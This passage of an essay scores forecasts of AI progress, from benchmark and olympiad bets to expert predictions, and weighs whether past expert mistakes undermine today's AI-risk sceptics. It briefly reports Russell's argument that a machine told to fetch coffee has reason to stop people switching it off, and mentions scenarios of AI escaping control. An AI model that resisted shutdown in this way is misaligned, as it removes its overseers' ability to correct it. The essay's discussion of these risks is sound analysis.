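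The record score of 50.3 per cent came out on the day of the deadline. One day earlier the best score was still about 7 per cent, and the same forecast would have been slightly too optimistic. A forecast for a single date can therefore look much better or worse than it was. But the forecasters had also given probabilities for other scores, and they gave a score as high as 50.3 per cent a very low probability. The platform limited how wide a range they could enter, which partly excuses this. But Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, gave only about a one in four chance of passing 50.3 per cent by 2026.

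Hypermind's forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, where they predicted 57 per cent and programs reached 68. They slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the program.

Steinhardt had thought the forecasts for the MATH benchmark too bold. His doctoral student Alexander Wei also thought everyone else too optimistic, and predicted a score of 30 per cent by July 2025. Wei, by then working at OpenAI, recalled his forecast in a post announcing that one of the company's models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post is reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

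Forecasts for the next year were much better. The best score on MATH rose to 69.6 per cent by June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that he had slightly overestimated this score and slightly underestimated the one on MMLU. The median forecast for MATH on the public forecasting site Metaculus was 76.3 per cent (Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*), which was also too high. Part of the gap arose because the contest excluded a method that would have added about ten points, as its developers had trained it on data that the rules did not allow.

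Steinhardt ranked the AI experts in the 2022 tournament above its superforecasters on these benchmarks, although he had earlier thought that experts underestimated progress more than anyone. He suggested that his earlier impression came from informal conversations, and that experts do better when they have to write down a number and have some reason to get it right. If so, the casual remarks in collections of mistaken dismissals may make experts look worse than their considered forecasts would.

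### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year for the world's best school pupils. In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI system would win gold by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms of their bet. Christiano put the probability of gold at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent probability that an AI system would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

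They agreed to settle the matter in bits, a measure of how far a result should shift trust from one forecaster to the other:

If AI wins gold: log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If it does not: log₂(92 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

One bit means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano thought even that might be too much, because neither man had studied the question for long and he had never worked in the field. He also said in advance that gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent.

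In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the olympiad's six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. The olympiad certified Google's result, but OpenAI had not officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Christiano accepted the outcome, according to a comment under his post. Yudkowsky won, but he had put the chance of gold only at 16 per cent or more, so unless his actual estimate was much higher, he too had thought it unlikely. A reader opened a play-money market on the question in 2022, and it stood at 58 per cent until another reader, who thought betting against gold was a bargain, bet it down to 40.

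Luck also helped the two systems win gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. An olympiad paper normally has two hard problems, but the 2025 paper had one extremely hard problem and five that were easy or of medium difficulty. Only one other paper since 2000 had been so lopsided. Both systems failed the hard problem and scored 35 points, just enough for gold, so they might well have won silver in an ordinary year. Christiano had written in 2022 that an AI system with four attempts would probably get one easy paper.

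His 4 per cent forecast held, but narrowly. In 2024 DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. Christiano normally counted number 6 as the hardest problem, but he counted number 3 instead if it was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. This was the case in 2024, and the systems failed to solve number 3. They also took up to three days on some problems, far longer than the rules allow.

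### The expert panel on hard programming problems

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters every month. In November and December 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark earlier that year, reported that the best model had solved none of the hard problems without outside tools.

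The median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent on the hard problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The benchmark's developers keep adding problems, and GPT-5.2 earned its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Later models may score lower on later sets, but the question is about the best score, which can no longer fall below 33 per cent. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and two of them had solved the same one. A model that solves five of 15 problems could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 60 per cent. The median expert was too pessimistic, but the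 set is too small to measure by how much.

### Sceptics who named a test

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI system would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent exams by 30 January 2029. ChatGPT had already got a D on one of Caplan's midterms. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued from a base rate, as he thought at least 95 per cent of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

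GPT-4 took the same exam in March 2023 and scored 73 out of 100, when 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year and even odds of an A or a B by 2029. He admitted, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning through luck. He then gave GPT-4 an exam for a new course, which could not have been in its training data, and it got the highest mark in the class (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

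His 95 per cent may be roughly right for new technologies in general, but it is little guide to a technology whose performance anyone can measure every few months, and he had judged that performance from a single model. GPT-4's results also varied by exam. Steven Landsburg, an economist whose work Caplan's midterm quotes, gave it nine questions from his own finals, and it scored 4 points out of 90, according to his *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. Barnett marked GPT-4's answers to Caplan's midterm himself and also gave it an A, but in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* he doubted that it was yet good enough to win him the bet.

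Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published a set of trick questions in *The Economist* in June 2022. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time in hours and minutes. Hofstadter called it "cluelessly clueless", because it had no idea that it had no idea. He was judging one model and described its answers fairly, although other users soon found that GPT-3 would reject many such questions if told that it could. Nine months after the article, GPT-4 usually recognised such questions as nonsense. Hofstadter had not predicted when models would improve, so this did not prove a forecast wrong, but he said in a 2023 interview that recent progress had shaken some of his deepest beliefs.

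In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that a machine trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He believed that no text explains this. By March 2023 GPT-4 could correctly say what happens to the object and explain why. His example was wrong, though he may still be right that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world.

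That same month he presented a more general argument. If each word-piece that a model writes has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of error is one in a thousand per piece, an answer of 1,000 pieces is right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces almost never. He concluded that nobody in their right mind would be using such models in five years. This calculation holds only if a model cannot correct its own mistakes. The 2025 olympiad systems wrote five long proofs without a logical gap, on a single submission each, which would be very unlikely if errors accumulated as he described. His forecast runs until 2028, and the leading models still write one piece at a time.

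Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of language models, has a better record with short-term forecasts. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year several companies would have models about as good as GPT-4, prices would fall sharply, nobody would have a reliable way to stop models from inventing facts, and there would be no massive advance, with GPT-5 either unreleased or disappointing. Nearly all of this was correct, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. His prediction of no massive advance is arguable, because in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and was much better at mathematics than earlier models.

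In 2022, Marcus had also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks included working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not accept. AI systems have since come close to converting the proofs, though the mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found show why that task is hard to score. No robot can yet cook in whatever kitchen it is given.

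In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared models with superforecasters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the best model scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

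Dominus (2026) disputes this in *The copier line*. On questions taken from prediction markets, the test gives each forecaster the market price, and none of the 527 entrants reliably did better than that price. A model can therefore score well by copying it. The human scores also date from July 2024. Metaculus found that professional forecasters were still slightly ahead of the bots in a tournament on events of early 2026. Silver was probably far too pessimistic, but this isn't settled.

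### Forecasts that expected too much

In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but in 2020 it had none. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He has scored them every New Year's Day since. He also keeps a chart of the dates by which car and technology executives had promised driverless cars, most of which passed without the cars being delivered.

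Brooks has also made mistakes, in the other direction. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a large American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks questions whether it counts, because remote staff help cars that get stuck. He also predicted that AI's next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, although they are a form of deep learning and he had expected something else.

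Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was true of many teams at Anthropic, but it was not true of programmers in general.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research within about two years. It predicted a score of 85 per cent by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9 per cent. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their predictions and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. At that rate, two years of predicted progress would take about three years.

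Metaculus users have also become more cautious, moving their median date for "weakly general AI" later between 2025 and 2026. To qualify, a single system must pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in school mathematics from images of the exam and learn an old Atari game called *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Few companies have a reason to build a system with this exact combination of abilities, so the date may depend on whether anyone chooses to. Nobody can tell whether the earlier date was too hopeful until such a system arrives.

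### The scores side by side

| Forecaster | Claim | Made | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | No driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | January 2018 | Waymo in 2024, disputed | Too pessimistic if Waymo counts |
| Musk | A million robotaxis in 2020 | April 2019 | None | Too optimistic |
| Hypermind | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 2021 | 50.3% | Too pessimistic |
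| Wei | 30% on MATH by July 2025 | 2021 | Passed in June 2022 | Too pessimistic |
| LeCun | A text-trained model will never learn what happens when a table moves | January 2022 | GPT-4 could explain it | Too pessimistic |
| Christiano | 8% for olympiad gold by 2025 | February 2022 | Gold | Too pessimistic |
| Christiano | 4% for the hardest olympiad problem | February 2022 | Not solved | Held |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% for olympiad gold by 2025 | February 2022 | Gold | Too pessimistic, by less |
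| Superforecasters | 2.3% for olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Gold | Too pessimistic |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% for olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Gold | Too pessimistic |
| Metaculus users | 76.3% on MATH by June 2023 | By June 2023 | 69.6% | Too optimistic |
| Caplan | No A on five of six exams by 2029 | January 2023 | One A within three months | Probably too pessimistic |
| Marcus | No massive advance or cure for invented facts in 2024 | March 2024 | Mostly so | Mostly held |
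| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Only at some teams | Too optimistic |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | April 2025 | 80.9% by the end of 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Silver | 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters | 2025 | Parity claimed in 2026, disputed | Probably too pessimistic |
| Expert panel | 14% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | Late 2025 | At least 33% | Too pessimistic |

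The five olympiad rows cover the same contests, so comparing how many forecasts were too pessimistic with how many were too optimistic means little. The kind of task matters more. Most of the forecasts that were clearly too pessimistic were about questions with quickly checkable answers, such as contest problems. Musk and Amodei were too optimistic about products and working habits, as Geoffrey Hinton had been about AI outperforming radiologists.

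### From benchmarks to work

In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people forecast both kinds of progress. Most of them were fairly new to AI, and half the group expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the year-end results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
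| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

People who already expected fast progress forecast the benchmarks fairly well, but on the last two questions their errors were large and went in opposite directions. AI revenue grew much faster than they expected. The survey had given them an old revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even starting from $6.4 billion, the two- or threefold growth that many of them assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion.

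Revenue shows that people find a product worth buying, but not that it can do their jobs. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are unusually tidy. Each gives quick feedback and few run in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A model can therefore outscore human experts on the benchmark without being able to automate their work.

METR, the research group that built RE-Bench, tested this gap in an experiment in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, while experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of nearly 40 per cent. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them faster.

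These forecasts were numerical and soon tested, and all of them were too optimistic. In the same year, other forecasters underestimated AI's chance of winning olympiad gold. But the experiment covered only a few programmers, using AI tools from a single season on code they already knew thoroughly. METR's follow-up with later tools suggested a gain in speed, but its estimate is unreliable because some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI.

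## Whether past mistakes count against AI sceptics

Forecasters have recently been wrong about AI in both directions, but people who warn about AI tend to cite much older mistakes. Yudkowsky did so in a 2017 essay, Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Ord in *The Precipice* (2020). They were answering people, many of them AI researchers, who said machines as capable as humans were too far off to worry about.

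### How Yudkowsky, Russell and Ord argue

Some researchers proposed starting safety work once artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do nearly everything a human mind can, was clearly close. Yudkowsky replied that there would be no clear sign. Wilbur Wright and Fermi knew as much about their subjects as anyone, yet he said each doubted his own invention two or three years before it worked. He argued that people who know less would notice even later. He thought "fifty years away" usually means only that the speaker cannot see how to do the thing, and an expert can be in that position whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two.

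Yudkowsky noticed that heads of AI laboratories kept giving the same reasons for thinking AGI was far off: they did not know how to build it, their own work was painfully hard, and their systems lacked common sense. But he argued that researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, because companies pay them to do what other people can't. He reckoned that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier.

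Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them agreed that AGI was very far off. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One named the Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Programs then got 50 to 60 per cent right, and the researcher doubted that they would reach 80 within the two years. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel was not basing its confidence on any real model of progress. But the Winograd forecast seems to have held, since programs did not pass 80 per cent until 2019, after the two years were up.

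His other evidence was a survey of 352 AI researchers. One group was asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and gave a 50% chance of this happening within about 45 years. A second group was asked when machines could take over every occupation, and gave the same odds for about 120 years. The two answers should be close, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. Part of the gap may have arisen because the second group had first estimated dates for a series of particular jobs. Such unstable answers are poor evidence that AGI is either near or far away.

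Russell relies mainly on Rutherford and Szilard. He writes that atomic energy went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than a day. This is wrong, because Szilard still had no element that would work. Russell also mentions experts who predicted that a computer would not win at Go until 2097 or later, which is Piet Hut's guess of a hundred years. He concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", particularly when our future is at stake. He compares AI researchers who deny that their field can succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. But in 2019 he thought AGI would take several more breakthroughs and was quite unlikely within the next few years.

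Ord is the most careful of the three. *Failures in technology forecasting?* quotes him as saying that confident denials by eminent scientists give us reason to be sceptical of a technology, but "not to bet our lives ...". He therefore treats a denial as evidence that makes a technology less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, retold Szilard's story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that a person can sometimes know before everyone else that a technology is possible, as Szilard did, and that even a great expert's first reaction can be a poor guide, as Fermi's "Nuts!" was. They suspect that the idea simply felt crazy to Fermi.

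If Anyone Builds It leaves out nearly everything between 1933 and 1939. It goes from Szilard's street crossing to Fermi's reply without mentioning the discovery of fission, and calls Hitler Germany's "new chancellor" when he had held the office for six years. Readers may conclude that Fermi was scoffing at Szilard's 1933 idea, although he was judging a newly discovered reaction. The book also describes Fermi as a sceptic almost until his reactor ran, which does not fit Herbert Anderson's memories of 1939.

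Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate that someone might defend Fermi by arguing that if chain reactions were possible, the earth would already have exploded. They reply that people can always find arguments that sound this plausible against true claims. That is correct, but people can also find such arguments against false ones, and Feynman's similar argument about polywater led him to the right answer.

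### Weak and strong conclusions

People draw conclusions of very different strength from these stories.

| Conclusion | What would have to be true | Does history show it? |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's denial is no guarantee | Eminent experts have sometimes wrongly denied a capability | Yes |
| Nobody should stake lives on a denial | The chance of error is not tiny, and an error could kill people | Only in part. The cases show that errors happen, but not how often, and not that AI is dangerous |
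| A denial is little evidence | Experts deny things that will arrive almost as often as things that won't | Unknown, because nobody has counted |
| A denial is a sign that arrival is near | Experts deny things more often just before they arrive | No |

Newcomb's article is enough to establish the first conclusion, and another example adds almost nothing. The second conclusion, Ord's, also requires a reason to think that AI could be deadly, which he argues for separately. The last two conclusions depend on comparing these cases with all the denials that proved correct, and Aird's objection about how people found the cases fully applies to them.

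The histories of flight and atomic energy even count against the last conclusion, that an expert's denial is a sign that a breakthrough is near. Joseph LeConte called flying machines impossible fifteen years before Kitty Hawk, and Rutherford doubted atomic energy in 1914 as well as in 1933. If experts deny that something is possible about equally often in every decade, a denial made today is no evidence of whether it will arrive next year.

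Yudkowsky makes the third claim, applied to dates, because he thinks experts would say much the same whether AGI was decades away or almost here. He does not draw the last conclusion, and says explicitly that he does not mean a breakthrough always arrives two years after somebody says "fifty years". His claim fits atomic energy, where nobody could have foreseen fission in 1933. It fits Go less well, because the networks of December 2014 led at least some observers to expect a win soon. He also thinks people can rarely forecast such dates with confidence more than a year or two ahead, which is equally a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AGI is near.

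Past predictions about AI have also been too optimistic. In 1955 the founders of the field proposed that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and machines that improve themselves. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an early researcher, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. A 1973 report for the British government concluded that no part of the field had yet had the major impact that researchers had promised. Russell, who recounts much of this history, accepts that the machines of the time were not good enough. Failed predictions like Simon's count against today's enthusiasts as much as Rutherford's mistake counts against today's sceptics.

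In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brooks relies on Amara's law, named after the forecaster Roy Amara. It holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. The law gives reason to doubt promises about next year, but not to deny that something will ever happen. It also leaves the length of the short run undefined.

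### What capability sceptics argue from

Comparing a modern sceptic with Newcomb or Rutherford is fair only if their reasoning is similar. Newcomb believed he had found a limit on every machine, while Rutherford's calculation covered one way of releasing energy. Other sceptics expect a technology to work but to spread slowly.

Few AI researchers have claimed a limit of Newcomb's kind. A 2016 report from Stanford's AI100 project did, saying that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell complains that the report offers no argument for this and asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Just as birds proved that flight was physically possible, the brain proves that intelligence is, but it does not prove that engineers can copy it soon or cheaply.

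Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people could not be called smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, argues from one route. He expects machines to match human intelligence eventually, but not by predicting text. One of his arguments compares what a child sees with what a language model reads. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerves at about two million bytes a second:

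16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The text used to train a large model comes to roughly the same amount, though a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. LeCun infers that text leaves out most of what a child learns about how objects behave. He wants systems that learn from video to predict in broad terms what will happen next, without predicting every pixel, and that use those predictions to plan.

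The calculation is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and children born blind learn to reason with far less data. LeCun also treats language models as more fixed than they are. Companies now train them on images as well as text and reward them for correct answers, so a limit on learning from text alone may not apply to the systems they sell. Similarly, Rutherford's figures for protons were right but did not cover neutrons. But unlike Rutherford in 1933, LeCun says what he thinks is missing, and others can test his alternative.

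Gary Marcus argues that neural networks work well on cases similar to the examples they learned from but are unreliable on others. In his view, a dependable system also needs explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary computer programs. He can cite AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program in which a network suggests steps and a rule-based engine checks what follows from them. He has also counted chatbots that write and run computer code as support. Counting them makes his view harder to test, because almost any successful system uses some ordinary software. The olympiad systems of 2025 are better evidence against him, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their models had written the proofs in plain language.

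In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how organisations work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until they rearranged whole buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons, and more slowly still in uses where mistakes can kill people.

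None of the famous mistakes refutes this argument. Airlines did not carry paying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane until 1939, 36 years after Kitty Hawk, and the first nuclear power stations opened more than fifteen years after the discovery of fission. But the atomic bomb took less than seven years, because it needed only one customer. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence about a danger that a single government, company or criminal group could create.

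Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and human stubbornness limit what anyone can achieve. This is closer to how Newcomb argued, but easier to test. The forecasting prediction has held so far, since the strongest claim anyone has made for AI systems is that they now match the best human forecasters.

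### Being wrong about capability and right about danger

Someone can underestimate AI badly and still be right that it will not cause a catastrophe. Sceptics about AI's capabilities can also take its risks seriously. Marcus doubts that current methods will lead to AGI, but in March 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and two months later he urged the US Senate to regulate them.

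In 1922 Francis Aston was optimistic that atomic energy could be harnessed and sceptical of its risks. Badash and colleagues quote a speech in which he welcomed atomic energy and compared a newspaper that wanted to suppress the research to apelike ancestors who had grumbled about cooked food. He was right about the energy, but the newspaper's fear looked much less foolish after Hiroshima.

Some doubts about AI's danger rest on doubts about its capability. Andrew Ng, who led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is mainly a claim about timing, so faster progress weakens it. Russell's answer does not depend on faster progress. He writes that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody could say in advance how long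 a solution would take.

Other doubts do not depend on how far AI progresses. LeCun argues that people want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. Russell replies that even without that drive, a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Newcomb's mistake about wings is not evidence for or against either argument.

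The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made another argument of this kind in 2014, in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*. He imagined that anyone could print small, cheap drones that kill people. Lanier thought it would make no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent them out, because the drones would do the killing. He wanted governments to control dangerous devices, and called the worry about AI a distraction. He added that no program was yet good enough to run such drones, but his argument does not depend on that.

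*ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, starts from much the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the main danger is the power such systems would give people, and how much easier they would make it to create dangerous technologies, whether or not a system ever escaped control. On this view, people who find a rogue machine implausible are wrong to dismiss the whole risk. Lanier's example supports this view better than his own, since an AI system that helped a terrorist design the drones would matter a great deal.

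The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fears of AI come from psychological biases. He writes that disaster scenarios are easy to invent in the "probability-free zone of our imaginations", and that they have always found an audience, from Pandora to Frankenstein. Russell similarly suspects that his opponents' AI100 report reflects tribalism. Either explanation may be true, but people can believe a correct claim for a bad reason, so neither settles how dangerous AI is.

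### Catastrophes that scientists dismissed

Risk sceptics can also cite famous cases in which scientists dismissed a possible disaster and it did not happen. In 1903, according to Badash and colleagues, Rutherford playfully suggested that a suitable detonator might start a wave of atomic disintegration that would turn the whole globe into helium. In his 1922 speech, Aston considered whether hydrogen fusion, if it got out of control, might detonate all the water on earth at once and turn the planet into a new star. He called the probability "too remote to be considered seriously", but gave no calculation.

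Physicists at Los Alamos did calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller had suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot gas radiates it away. They assumed that nuclei react about as readily as physics could allow, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature, by a factor of about 1.6 in the worst case.

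This was a much better dismissal than Aston's, because it covered every temperature a bomb could reach. But the report called further work highly desirable, because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Ord notes that physicists got another thermonuclear calculation wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about 15 megatons of force instead of the expected 6, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion.

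Sceptics have correctly dismissed predictions that the world would end, but this is weak evidence that such dismissals are reliable. If one had been wrong, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that the sceptics were right, even if they were just lucky.

Smaller disasters do not have this problem, because people survive to investigate them. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) recounts the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers at the company that built its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and argued for hours against launching. A NASA official said he was appalled by their recommendation, and the company's managers overruled them. The launch went ahead and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers guessed about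 one in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

The *Challenger* engineers had helped to design the rockets and had identified the part that would fail. Price accepts that nobody is in that position with AGI, which does not exist yet. The case therefore does not show that warnings about AI are equally well founded. It is still a reason to examine who dismisses a warning, because managers under pressure may dismiss one that is specific and well founded.

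### The reply from unequal stakes

Many people who warn about AI say they do not need to show that sceptics are usually wrong. Price states the principle as "Big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Rabi had made much the same point to Fermi about a ten per cent chance of death. Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to set the risk from AI aside, even if they are experts, just as criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

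He suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million ends in a serious accident, and he treats this as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. For a population of eight billion, it comes to

8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800 expected deaths

Price mainly criticises a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed other risks. He objects that the editors could not possibly have had the expertise to justify the certainty this advice required.

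But the principle has no natural limit. Aston gave no figure, but suppose the chance of detonating the oceans had been one in a billion. With about two billion people alive in 1922, the expected loss would have been two lives, which would justify paying a physicist to check but hardly justify stopping nuclear research. If one also counts everyone who might live in the next million years, the expected loss becomes enormous, and almost any precaution seems justified. Bayesian Investor's *The Precipice* (2020) imagines a chance as remote as being hit by a meteorite while caught in a tornado on the day one wins the lottery. It argues that even odds this low would hardly excuse a strict utilitarian from devoting most of life to helping people in the distant future.

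Anyone can invent a disaster with a tiny probability, including one that a precaution would cause. Stopping AI research might leave humanity without the means to survive some future plague. If every such possibility counts in full, the argument from unequal stakes supports both stopping research and speeding it up, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *If Anyone Builds It* that Szilard's story does not teach us to worry about every remote possibility that might kill us, and that a sufficiently remote one is not worth thinking about. Ord puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten, and has argued that one in 100 would still make it a global priority. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that he offers his numbers only as the right order of magnitude. At one in 100, taking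 precautions is ordinary prudence, like insuring a house. But that argument requires evidence that the chance is nearer one in 100 than one in a billion, and the mistakes of Newcomb and Rutherford do not provide it.

How much evidence should be required also depends on the precaution. Slate Star Codex repeats a joke that sceptics and believers both say a couple of bright people should start work on the problem and nobody should panic or ban AI research, and differ only in which they say first. When believers asked only for that much, even a small chance of disaster was enough to justify it. Some of them now want governments to forbid the most capable systems, which would do far more harm if the danger proved imaginary, so they need correspondingly better evidence.

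### Experts on both sides

When Russell and his co-author revised their AI textbook in 2010, most people who thought superhuman AI might be harmful were outside the field. Yudkowsky wrote his 2017 essay against a similar consensus. Russell and Yudkowsky could both fairly compare themselves with someone who doubted Rutherford.

Experts no longer agree about the danger from AI. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, although the median answer was about 5 per cent. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell went further than the company heads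 and backed a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

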